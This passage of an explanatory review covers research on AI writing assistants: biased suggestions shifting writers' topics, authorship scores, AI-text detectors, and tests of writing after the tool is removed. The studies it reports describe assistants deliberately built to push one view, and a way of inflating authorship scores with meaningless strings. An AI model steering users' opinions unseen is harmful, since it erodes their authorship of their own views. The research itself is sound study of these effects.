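They then divided each assisted session into writing bursts, the text a writer produced between two pauses, and paired each burst with the suggestion that appeared when the writer stopped. Because a single sentence can cover both loneliness and bullying, GPT-4o split the text into segments and gave each a topic. The researchers discarded segments that matched no topic, such as "social media is good for society". They estimated from a sample that topics missing from their list made up 4.7 per cent of the data.

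The critical assistant mostly suggested text about harms such as addiction, bullying and loneliness, while the favourable one focused on global connections and access to information. The essays shifted towards the topics the assistants suggested. About 18.6 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions concerned addiction and distraction, as did 14.5 per cent of the text in the essays written with it. Passages on this topic that people had typed themselves made up 7.5 per cent.

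Across all the topics, each additional percentage point in a topic's share of suggestions was associated with 0.64 points more in its share of the final text and 0.24 points more in its share of self-typed text. Bhat and colleagues also found that each suggestion an individual writer saw on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on it, about two of which the writer had typed.

Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97, and the odds that it appeared in text the writer had typed by 1.65. If 20 in 100 people would have mentioned bullying without a suggestion, these ratios imply that about 50 would mention it after seeing one, and about 29 would type something about it themselves.

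These ratios probably overstate the suggestions' influence. GPT-3 continues whatever is on the page, so someone who has just typed a sentence about bullying is likely to see a suggestion about bullying. The analysis totals suggestions and words over the whole session, so it loses the order of events, even though recording that order is the main reason to keep a log. A better test would count only topics the writer had not mentioned before the suggestion appeared.

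Bhat and colleagues say that their work is not strictly causal. The differences between the groups are better causal evidence, because the assistants were assigned at random. These differences show that the assistants changed what people wrote about, but not how much of the change came from ideas that writers picked up and developed in their own words.

### How writers responded to suggestions

Bhat and colleagues recruited 19 new people in the United States and Britain to write the same kind of post with a biased assistant. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer replayed each session, paused wherever a suggestion had appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking. This is more reliable than asking people to describe an hour's work from memory, though the writers may still have made their reasons sound more orderly than they were.

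Based on the interviews, the researchers describe a pattern they call reactive writing. A reactive writer begins by judging the tool's suggestions, whereas writers normally begin by searching memory for something to say. In terms of Flower and Hayes's model, reactive writers review before they plan. The pattern starts with attention capture. Suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, just as people were working out their next sentence. One participant, who began typing faster to keep the suggestions away, said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

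The log timings are consistent with this. People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues estimated that people writing alone, given their natural pauses, would have seen suggestions for 72 seconds. They attribute the difference to reading and judging suggestions, and consider this a conservative estimate.

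In agreement-governed inclusion, the writer keeps a suggestion if it seems acceptable. The threshold was often low. Several people accepted text because it did not contradict what they meant to say, or because it was well written. One person took the polished sentences as a sign that their source knew the subject, and after the fourth suggestion began accepting them without reading to the end.

In post-hoc personalisation, writers adapt suggestions they have accepted. One person accepted a claim that social media connects people around the world, then added their own experience to explain how. The same person cut the word "overall" from a sentence calling social media good for society because they were unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. These edits made the text more personal but usually kept the idea. Rejected suggestions also influenced what people wrote about. Two people who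 disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media wrote counter-arguments to it.

Writers felt in control during almost all of this because they could refuse or change anything, but they did not control which ideas came up. One person admitted drifting from a neutral position and was "fine with it".

Knowing more about how a writing tool works may not help people catch its errors. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues had 48 people write cover letters in a version of the CoAuthor editor modified to include suggestions with spelling and grammar errors. Participants who had watched a video explaining how the system worked, as well as how to use it, found it easier to use. They also tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more errors. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but the sample was small.

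### Whether agreeing makes an idea one's own

There is a good case that agreeing with a suggestion is enough to make it the writer's own. Writers have always taken ideas from books, editors and friends, and few people think an argument stops being theirs because they first heard it elsewhere. If the grant writer reads "find better jobs", thinks of three students who did, and could defend the claim to the foundation, she holds that view for her own reasons. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants agreed with suggestions that hadn't come to mind while writing, so the tool worked as a reminder for that person.

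Many statements about a subject are true and therefore easy to agree with, but a person's opinion consists largely of which ones they think matter most. One participant planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". That participant may have believed every sentence and still produced an essay with a different balance from the one they intended.

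The second argument seems stronger for writers who have not yet made up their minds. Someone with a settled view can check a suggestion against it, so accepting the suggestion is meaningful, while someone without one can check only whether the suggestion is plausible. Agreeing with a sentence may therefore be enough to make it the writer's own, but not the emphasis of the whole essay. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his. Researchers could similarly have participants list their reasons before the assistant appears, then compare each list with the log.

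Asking writers afterwards which parts they produced with AI is a poor substitute for logging their sessions. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each, doing each step sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they tried to recall which ideas and sentences they had produced with AI. When they had used the chatbot to come up with an idea but written the sentence alone, their odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95 per cent lower than when they had done both steps alone. If people were right 95 per cent of the time about their unassisted work, they would be right only about 49 per cent of the time in the mixed case.

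Post-hoc personalisation also produces this combination of a borrowed idea and a self-written sentence. Participants overestimated their accuracy, so a writer who remembers having thought of an idea may be wrong.

Feelings of ownership do not show whether ChatGPT augments or replaces a writer either. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (Jelson, Manesh et al., 2026) logged the queries, keystrokes and pastes of 77 students. Some used ChatGPT to find ideas, some to edit and others to write for them. Students who relied on it for planning reported about as much ownership as those who relied on it for reviewing, although ideas are more likely to enter an essay during planning.

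### Limited and unlimited access to a chatbot

The studies of inline suggestions don't show what happens when writers have to ask for help. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) had 24 students write a short essay on whether students should choose courses for interest or for jobs. They randomly assigned eight students to write without AI, eight to send up to three prompts to a chatbot that gave short, general guidance, and eight to use the chatbot freely. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

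Students with more access to AI spent more time on their essays. Those without AI took 22.5 minutes on average, those with limited access 27.8 and those with unlimited access 30.4. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's study worked much faster with ChatGPT, but many of them submitted its draft, while most of these students began writing by themselves and turned to the chatbot later. Some of the additional time also went into longer essays. Essays averaged 329 words without AI, 439 with limited access and 383 with unlimited access. Students with limited access spent slightly less time on each word than those without AI, and students with unlimited access spent the most.

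Students with unlimited access sent 4.5 prompts on average, and those with limited access sent 2.5. Both groups asked mainly for ideas and arguments. The unlimited group also used 36 per cent of its prompts for small changes such as rephrasing, while the limited group used 35 per cent for major revisions and 20 per cent for small changes. Students with only three prompts have a reason to save them for larger problems. But the limited chatbot also had instructions to encourage students to develop their own ideas, so the cap may not explain the difference.

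Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, nearly a third of the time. The two groups' essays received almost identical grades. Christenson and colleagues call this a pilot study, and it is more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether schools should limit students' prompts.

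### What logs leave out

The most detailed evidence here comes from GPT-3 and from suggestions that researchers deliberately biased. Bhat and colleagues chose a strongly opinionated assistant because it makes the process easier to see, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how often it occurs. A current model would write better sentences, which might make people less wary, but it might also follow a writer's intentions more closely. An ordinary assistant would not be instructed to take sides, but it would still suggest some ideas and leave out others.

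The tasks were also short. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study wrote for about four minutes, too little time to reconsider an idea they had accepted. Someone who spends a week on a grant application can delete an idea she accepted days earlier. We don't know from these studies whether people do this, because none followed a text for more than one session.

A log covers only the software it is attached to. Christenson and colleagues relied on Google Docs histories, which captured major revisions but missed small edits. Even a complete record of keystrokes does not show whether a writer paused to think or to answer the door. Suppose a teacher told the grant writer last month about a student who had found work, and she had planned to mention it. If the tool suggests "find better jobs" before she gets there, the log will show the idea as the tool's. The log will also show an argument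 as hers if she reads it in a chatbot on her phone and then types it into the application.

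## Scores of the human share of a text

Few teachers or editors have time to replay a session log, and many would prefer a single number for how much of a text came from the person. The easiest way to get one is to count words. Suppose the grant writer types 160 words of notes into a chatbot, giving her reasons for funding the reading classes, the evidence for each and the order to present them in. The AI turns the notes into a 650-word application. She pastes it into her document, replaces 20 words and submits it, so the argument is hers but nearly all the wording is the AI's.

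### Counting words and edits

*NIRVANA* (Jelson, Jang and colleagues, 2026) calculated the share of the text in 77 students' finished essays that the students had typed themselves rather than pasted from ChatGPT. By that measure, the grant writer contributed 20 words out of 650, or 3 per cent. Her notes don't count because she typed them into the chat window.

The measure can understate or overstate a student's contribution. A student who writes a whole essay, asks ChatGPT to revise it and pastes in the result scores 0. One student in the study gave ChatGPT the assignment, took ideas from its answer and then typed the essay alone, which put that student in the group with the highest scores.

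Jelson and colleagues also calculated the student's share of all words added or deleted during writing, which counts work that does not survive into the final text. Eleven students had mostly written their own drafts and then replaced them with ChatGPT's text. They had typed only 9 per cent of their final words on average but accounted for 64 per cent of the additions and deletions. The grant writer would still score only 6 per cent, because she did her planning outside the document.

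Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Translation researchers have long measured how much work people do on machine drafts, and *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) notes that writing researchers have adopted similar methods. The grant writer's application differs from the AI's draft by 20 replacements. She may have barely read the draft, or her notes may have been so thorough that it needed little fixing. People who brief the AI well therefore score lower on edit distance. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study also left most AI paragraphs unchanged, often because they liked them.

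### Detecting AI wording and AI ideas

AI-text detectors estimate from the wording alone whether an AI wrote a passage, so they need neither a draft nor a log. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five of them on reviews of scientific papers. To make some of these reviews, they extracted the key points from reviews that people had written before the age of LLMs, then had an LLM expand them. In the harder of their two test sets, the commercial detector Pangram classed 92.6 per cent of these expanded reviews as "AI" and only 5.8 per cent as "Mixed". Pangram would very probably give the grant writer's application the same label as one generated from a title.

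The label has some justification. The LLM had the scientific paper as well as the key points, and its reviews were about four times as long as the points, so it probably added some content of its own. But Saha and colleagues think "mixed" describes these reviews best.

Detectors also misclassify text with much lighter AI use. Pangram classed as "AI" 3.1 per cent of human reviews that an LLM had only polished, which many conferences allow. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a 3 per cent error rate across all of them would mean about 2,250 false accusations. Similarly, the newer detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026) class at most 3 per cent of polished reviews as AI-generated, but 90 to 100 per cent of those an LLM wrote, including the ones it expanded from a person's points.

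People publicly debated the difference between words and ideas in August 2026, after Pangram classified a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller readily agreed that he had used AI. Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, replied that what matters is whether the argument is the author's own.

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, tried to build a detector that could answer Gigot's question. They used LLMs to reduce a million web documents to outlines, in which each item gives the role of a passage (such as "evaluation") and briefly describes its content. They then reworded the outlines to remove traces of the original style, so that a classifier would have to rely mainly on the ideas. They trained the classifier to predict from each outline whether Pangram had labelled the document human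 or AI.

IdeaLens classed 94.9 per cent of documents as AI when an LLM wrote them from only a topic, but 6.8 per cent when the LLM worked from a full outline of a human document. The latest version of Pangram flagged 92.4 per cent of the documents written from outlines. Rajendhran and colleagues also asked people to write 50 stories from AI outlines without seeing the AI's prose. IdeaLens flagged 68 per cent of those stories and Pangram flagged 8 per cent. On this evidence, IdeaLens would probably classify the grant writer's application correctly.

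A yes-or-no answer on whether a text's ideas came from AI is less useful if the writer supplied three reasons and the AI supplied two. IdeaLens's training labels are also weak evidence of who supplied the ideas, because they record who wrote the words, and Rajendhran and colleagues had to assume that the ideas came from the same source. IdeaLens classed the ideas in Druckenmiller's article as AI-generated too, but the researchers caution that such a prediction is not direct evidence of how he wrote it.

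### Surprisal and the score built on it

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a score that can give a person credit for what they put in the prompt. It uses surprisal, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict a text. An LLM gives every possible next word a probability. After "adults in our classes learn to read and", it would give "write" a high probability and "juggle" a low one. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a word with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of about 0.7 and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 6.9. Adding up the surprisal of every word gives the total for the text. (LLMs actually work with tokens, which are often parts of words.)

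Xie and colleagues calculate this total twice, once with the person's input in front of the model and once without it. If *x* is the input, *y* the finished text and *I* the surprisal, then the score is

score = 1 − *I*(*y* given *x*) / *I*(*y*)

Suppose a text has a surprisal of 100 units without the prompt and 40 with it. The score is 1 − 40/100, or 0.6, because the prompt reduced the surprisal by 60 per cent. If the prompt did not make the text any easier to predict, the score would be 0. The grant writer's notes would make the reasons and figures in her application much easier to predict, so she would get credit for them even though she typed almost none of the final text.

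When the prompt is unavailable, Xie and colleagues estimate the least a person must have contributed. They assume that an LLM given a suitable prompt would produce text whose average surprisal per token stays below a limit, which they set at about 0.55 for Llama 3. A text that averages 0.85 without any prompt then scores 1 − 0.55/0.85, or about 0.35.

### How well the score matched people's judgements

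To test the score, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of news articles, scientific abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. They had LLMs write new versions from decreasing amounts of human material: the full text to polish, a summary, a title, or a subject of two to four words. Poems had no subject-only version. Scores fell in that order. In a later reproduction with 30 news articles, the average scores were 0.85 for polishing, 0.71 for a summary, 0.54 for a title and 0.49 for a subject.

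Three annotators compared 1,500 pairs of prompts and outputs and chose the one with the greater human contribution. The score matched the majority's choice in 96 per cent of pairs, and the version that needs no prompt matched it in 93 per cent.

That agreement is limited evidence for the score, partly because Xie and colleagues left out pairs whose scores were within 0.1 of each other, which are the hardest to rank. Their instructions also defined human contribution as the share of the output's information that came from the person, which is what the score estimates. The annotators' rankings therefore show that the score follows this definition. The annotators could not decide, as a teacher might, that a single original argument was worth more than a page of routine detail.

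### Meaningless strings that raise the score

The four levels of help have another weakness as a test, because someone who gives the AI a full draft supplies both more ideas and more material to copy than someone who gives it a title. A score that measured only copying would therefore put the levels in the same order as one that measured ideas. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) separated copying from ideas by giving the AI meaningless material that it could copy.

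Researchers asked LLMs to write news articles from a title and to include eight random identifiers, such as "PX-7A9-A11". With Llama 3.1, adding the identifiers raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.75, higher than for articles written from a summary of the key ideas, even though the identifiers added nothing to the story.

Articles with and without identifiers differ in other ways, so Amin and colleagues also ran a test in which the text stayed the same. They added identifiers to the end of finished articles and scored each article twice, with and without the identifiers in the recorded prompt. Including them in the prompt raised the average score by 32 to 51 points out of 100, depending on the model, and the score rose in all 2,100 combinations of model and article. For Llama 3.1, the average rose from 17 to 68. Putting different identifiers of the same kind in the prompt produced only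 part of the gain. The other 16 to 29 points came from the exact match between the identifiers in the prompt and those in the article.

The effect was even larger when the models worked the identifiers into the articles. Articles by DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 85 per cent human when the scorer had the full prompt and 15 per cent when it had only the ordinary request for an article. Scorers could easily have different information in practice. An AI company can record everything that reached the model, including hidden instructions and pasted files, while a teacher may see only what the student typed, so they could reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

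The version that needs no prompt also fails. Adding eight random identifiers raised its estimate of the human share for Llama 3.1 from 0.36 to 0.68, because random strings are hard to predict.

### Why rare strings count for so much

Amin and colleagues show that the score for a whole text is an average of the scores for its parts, weighted by each part's surprisal. Suppose the body of an article has a surprisal of 400 units and scores 0.40, so the prompt reduces the 400 to 240. Someone adds identifiers worth another 100 units, and because they are in the prompt, their surprisal falls to 5, a score of 0.95. The total has gone from 500 to 245, and the score is now 0.51. The same result comes from weighting the two parts:

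0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

The identifiers carry a fifth of the surprisal, so they get a fifth of the weight, regardless of their length or meaning. If the recorded prompt omits them, their 100 units barely fall, so the total falls only from 500 to about 340 and the score drops to 0.32. In Amin and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1, eight identifiers carried about half the surprisal of an article of roughly 200 words. Padding barely raises the score of text that already scores highly, and it did not raise the score of a polished human draft.

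The score is correct if "human contribution" means only the information a person supplies, since the person did supply the identifiers. But Xie and colleagues themselves say that informational contribution is not the same as creativity or originality, and a teacher or copyright office is unlikely to read the term so narrowly. The trick is also easy to spot, since most editors would notice "PX-7A9-A11" in a news story. When Amin and colleagues tried a subtler version, requiring a couple of rare words, scores rose by only about three points.

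Honest documents contain similar strings, though. A grant application includes the charity's registration number, its address and the names of its staff. If the grant writer pastes these into her prompt, they may raise her score more than her best argument does. Removing all names and numbers before scoring would also remove the number of adults who finished the charity's course, which may be the most useful thing she supplied.

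### Comparing a text with what the model would write anyway

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object to the other half of Xie and colleagues' calculation, the surprisal without the person's input. It assumes that the model has been told nothing, but even a user who makes the least effort has to name the task. Sharma and colleagues instead start from what the model would write if it knew only the task, such as writing a grant application for adult reading classes.

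In one method, software lists the facts in a document, and a model writes a new version from that list. The software measures how unlikely a model given only the task would be to write the new version, and does the same for a document that the model wrote without help. If the new version is less likely, the software removes facts from the list until the difference disappears. The score is the share of facts removed. The median score was 0.7 for 100 news articles by people and 0 for articles that the same model wrote from the headlines.

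The original wording matters much less because the model rewrites every document before scoring it. Sharma and colleagues condensed the human articles to bullet points and had the AI turn the bullet points back into articles, which is close to what the grant writer did. On average, these versions scored much like the originals.

This method measures how far a text departs from the model's default, not who thought of the ideas. If the grant writer works out on her own that reading classes help people find jobs, she gets little credit, because any model would produce the same reason. School essays scored lower than news articles, probably because they contain fewer obscure facts. Invented statistics would probably raise the score too, since a model cannot predict them. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the score as proof of authorship or using it to penalise anyone.

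### What a transcript cannot show

Better scoring cannot show whether a writer wrote her own prompt. Suppose the grant writer's prompt and application give a score of 0.6, which is right if the notes in the prompt are her own. If she had pasted in notes from another chatbot, her contribution would be close to 0, but the prompt and application would look the same. Anyone who sees only those two texts has to give the same score in both cases. The safest score is 0.3, which would be wrong by about 0.3 either way, while a score of 0.6 could be wrong by about 0.6.

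Amin and colleagues prove more generally that if a record is consistent with several histories, any method that uses only the record must, in the worst case, be off by at least half the gap between the highest and lowest human contributions in those histories. A more capable model would not help, because the record lacks the information needed to tell the histories apart. The possible error grows with how much a prompt seems to show about its author.

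This is a limit on the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller. If a teacher knows that hardly any students use a second chatbot to write their prompts, the scores could be accurate on average for the class but would still be poor evidence against a particular student.

### What the scores are good for

Surprisal scores measure how much a given record helps a given model predict a given text. They are useful in experiments, where researchers can know who wrote the prompts. A team comparing two writing tools could use the score to check how much of the participants' notes reached the final text, if it used the same model throughout, because scores from different models are not comparable.

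Amin and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a score should name the text, the record and the model used to compute it, and test how much the score changes when meaningless strings are added to the prompt. They also recommend showing how much each passage contributed to the score. A reader could then see, for example, whether most of the grant writer's 0.6 came from the charity's address.

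For claims about one person's work, they want evidence of how the text was written, such as session logs that a third party can authenticate, revision histories, or content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and changes. Such evidence narrows down how the text could have been produced. For example, notes that grew sentence by sentence over an afternoon, with several changes of mind, are unlikely to have come from a second chatbot. Someone would still have to judge how much the notes mattered.

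Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, used records of conversations to measure contributions that a count of typed words would miss. They used LLMs to break 638 real chats, nearly half of them about writing, into the requirements that the user and the AI had set for the result. They then traced who had introduced each requirement or led the other to introduce it. The AI's share of this influence was only 11 to 26 per cent, but it grew as the requirements became more specific. The grant writer, for example, might choose employment as the theme while the AI decides that the application needs a paragraph on childcare.

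Ten people then looked at the same kind of analysis of their own chats, and their ratings of how much they and the AI had contributed shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues see this as evidence that people misjudge their own share. When the researchers checked samples by hand, the tracing was more than 90 per cent accurate, but with so few participants it is hard to tell how much the analysis corrected people's impressions and how much it persuaded them.

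## Tests of writing after the tool is taken away

Even a perfect measure of the human share of a text would describe only that text. The grant writer who supplies 60 per cent of an application might become a better writer or learn nothing. To find out which, researchers have people write again without the AI, which is called an unassisted follow-up test.

Researchers usually assign people at random to practise a task with or without AI, then have everyone do a new task of the same kind without it. If the AI augmented its users, they should do at least as well as those who practised without it. If it replaced them, the practice should not have improved their skills, and may have weakened them.

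People may score low after using AI because they lost a skill they once had, or only because they missed the practice that the other group got. Including a group that does not practise at all helps to tell these two causes apart.

### Learning from a revised letter

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ran three large experiments on cover letters. In the first, 2,238 people revised a badly written letter as a test of their starting ability. They then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making the text easy to navigate. One group practised on a second letter with an AI tool that instantly revised it according to the principles. Another group practised without AI, and a third did not practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, with money at stake.

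On a test without AI, people who had practised with AI scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone and 0.47 higher than those who had not practised. A day later, 87 per cent of participants returned for another test without AI, and the gaps were 0.41 and 0.46. Yet during practice, the AI group had made about a quarter as many keystrokes as those who practised alone and reported less effort.

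The people who practised alone were a weak comparison group, though. A day later, they did no better than people who had not practised at all, probably because they had practised for only about four minutes. The experiment therefore can't show how AI would compare with a term of weekly essays, which might teach a student a good deal.

The second experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the AI tool with stronger alternatives. Everyone revised a letter alone and returned the next day to improve it. Some used the AI tool and some searched Google for examples and tips. Others received comments and a rewritten version from one of 49 professional editors, who had 25 years of experience on average. On a new letter without help, the AI group scored 0.46 standard deviations above the Google group and 0.20 above the group with editors.

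The comparison with editors depends on how the letters are measured. GPT-4o scored them on how well they followed the five principles, which the AI tool had also followed when revising the practice letters. The scoring therefore rewarded people who had seen those particular principles applied most faithfully. Bias towards AI prose is a smaller concern, since GPT-4o's scores agreed with human ratings about as well as the human raters agreed with each other. Lira and colleagues also showed pairs of letters to other people and asked which applicant they would be more likely to interview. By this measure, the AI group did as well as the group with editors, which is still impressive for a tool that responds instantly.

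The third experiment, with 2,003 people, helps explain the gains. One group only looked at an AI-revised letter, which they could not edit and which was not labelled as AI-written. On the unaided test, they did as well as people who had practised with the tool, so using the tool apparently added no benefit beyond seeing a good example. They also did 0.37 standard deviations better than people who had practised alone, and this advantage remained a day later.

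During practice, the AI came close to replacing the writers because it produced most of the revised letter, yet their unaided writing was better afterwards. AI can replace a writer's work on a text and augment the writer's skill in the same session, which is a good reason to test for the two separately.

Asking people what they learned would not have revealed this, because those who practised with AI in the first experiment thought they had learned about as much as the other groups did. When the researchers described that experiment to 150 outsiders, nearly two-thirds predicted that people would learn more by practising alone than by practising with AI.

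### Brain activity and recall

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is better known than the study by Lira's team, and its conclusion is much gloomier. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays in groups of 18 that used ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. They wore electroencephalography (EEG) headsets, which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers estimated connectivity, or how strongly activity at one electrode was linked to activity at another, and found it strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes after finishing.

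Those three sessions did not include a test without the tool. We would expect someone who pasted in a paragraph to recall it poorly. Poor recall shows that the person did not compose the sentence, but not that they have become worse at composing sentences.

The fourth session came closer to a follow-up test. Eighteen participants returned, chose a topic they had already written about, and swapped conditions, so former ChatGPT users now wrote without tools. Their brain connectivity was higher than the no-tools group's in its first session but lower than that group's later peaks, and they reused phrases from their ChatGPT essays. Even so, Kosmyna and colleagues report that both the teachers and an AI judge gave their essays high scores, so the most direct measure of how well they wrote alone showed no clear harm.

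The other participants in that session had written alone three times and now received ChatGPT. They showed more brain connectivity than the ChatGPT group had in the earlier sessions, and better recall. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, presented this as support for delaying AI until after some thinking and drafting. That may be good advice, but the participants were returning to a familiar topic, which could by itself have helped them remember what they wrote. No group wrote alone or used ChatGPT for a fourth time, so nobody can separate the effect of the switch from the effect of repetition.

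Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raised further problems in a comment on Kosmyna's paper. They calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and Kosmyna's team did not clearly explain how they corrected for running so many. The team also reported in one place that the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately in the fourth session, and in another that they quoted less accurately.

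Stanković and colleagues also doubt the interpretation of the brain data. Lower connectivity could reflect a different strategy, a shift in attention or less motivation rather than less thinking. If delegating work builds up a "cognitive debt", as the original paper's subtitle suggests, people who used a search engine should have quoted their essays less well than people without tools, but the two groups did about equally well. The project's web page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* says that the study is preliminary and that its conclusions should be treated with caution. The results justify a larger experiment, but they are weak evidence that ChatGPT makes people worse at writing.

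### Persistence in fractions and reading

The best evidence of harm after AI use comes from tasks that involve no writing. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Participants in the AI groups worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

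In the first fractions experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent in the control group. They also skipped more problems (20 per cent against 11). Part of the gap arose because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. People with AI could pass that check without knowing how to do fractions, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group.

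The second experiment screened people with a test before the AI became available. The AI group answered 71 per cent of questions correctly and the control group 77 per cent, a smaller gap than in the first experiment. The difference in how many questions the groups skipped was small enough to be due to chance. In the reading experiment, which used practice questions for the SAT, a US college entrance exam, the AI group answered 76 per cent correctly and the control group 89 per cent. The AI group skipped 8 per cent of the questions and the control group 1 per cent.

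How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. This comparison is less reliable than the one between the randomly assigned groups because people chose how to use the tool, although their scores before the AI appeared were similar.

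Liu and colleagues warn against generalizing their findings to every task, so the results may not apply to writing, even though writers also have to persist when they get stuck. The reading comprehension result is the most relevant because reviewing a draft involves reading comprehension, but that is still very different from composing an essay.

### Students who wrote again a week later

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested essay writing after a longer delay, with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI, and about two-thirds of those allowed to use it did so, nearly always ChatGPT running GPT-4o. All students then took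 a knowledge test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without help.

Students who had been allowed to use AI answered 63 per cent of the first test correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the others. A week later they were still about five percentage points ahead. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations both times.

Access to AI improved the overall quality of students' essays only slightly while they had it, by an amount that could be chance. A week later, writing without it, the students who had been allowed AI scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than the others on style and clarity and 0.26 higher on relevance to the question. Their 0.20 advantage in overall quality could again be chance. Contractor and Reyes graded each essay in several ways, so an occasional significant result is not surprising. Both essays were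 also about gene editing, so these students may have written better because they knew more about the topic, not because they had become better writers.

The students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. Their total time hardly changed, probably because they had little else to do in the laboratory. Contractor and Reyes point out that outside a laboratory many students use AI to finish sooner, and that these students might learn less overall even if they learn more per minute.

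The researchers also had an LLM classify the students who used ChatGPT by their conversations. It classed 49 per cent as augmentation users, who mainly had ChatGPT explain things, and 32 per cent as automation users, who had it do the work. With AI, the automation users' essays were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later their advantage was 0.02. The augmentation users' advantage was 0.05 with AI and 0.22 a week later.

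One would expect this pattern if AI had replaced the first group and augmented the second. But the students chose how to use AI, and I estimate from the percentages that the two groups contained only about 23 and 35 people. The augmentation users' 0.22 could be chance. The automation users did not end up behind the students who had no AI, but their essays showed no lasting gain.

### Why the results differ

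Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the AI gave people. A revised cover letter shows the reader what improved, such as shorter sentences and a main point that comes first, whereas the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 does not show how to find a common denominator. Lira and colleagues make this argument and doubt that examples would help as much in maths or programming. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a consistent result from an experiment in secondary-school maths. Unrestricted AI improved students' practice but lowered their later unaided scores, while a tutor that guided them through the problems largely avoided the harm.

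A finished grant application shows how to order three reasons, but not how the author found them or why she dropped a fourth. Writers therefore probably learn style and layout from examples better than they learn planning, though nobody has tested this directly.

AI feedback on a writer's own draft may also teach less than hoped. The Hechinger Report describes a trial by Jennifer Meyer, now at the University of Vienna, in which 200 German secondary-school students received AI feedback on an essay they had drafted in English. Their revisions were better than those of 250 students who revised without feedback, but the two groups did equally well when they wrote about a new topic. Lira's participants, who were given an AI's rewrite, did improve. The kind of AI help that best protects a writer's authorship is therefore not always the kind that teaches most.

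Most of the evidence for making an effort before using AI comes from tasks other than writing. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), an article about AI in scholarship, describes an experiment by Wong and Qiu on creative problem-solving. People who used ChatGPT freely did better while they had it, but the advantage disappeared when they worked alone. Those who had to think of their own ideas before using ChatGPT to develop them did best on the later task. In Lira's first and third experiments, people had AI from the start of practice and still learned. The order may matter more when the task is to find ideas, which writing a cover letter from supplied facts hardly requires.

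Liu and colleagues found a loss and Lira and colleagues found a gain, but both tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the delay before testing can't explain the opposite results. The participants in Liu and colleagues' study may have been briefly reluctant to work without AI. One possible explanation the paper proposes is that a few minutes of instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. That feeling could fade overnight. Longer delays are useful mainly for checking whether a gain or a loss lasts.

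Incentives may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on correct answers and that skipping carried no penalty. Lira's participants could earn money for a good letter, and the Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays. People who have just lost a convenient tool are more likely to give up when there is no penalty for it. A charity's grant writer with a deadline is more like the participants who were rewarded for good work.

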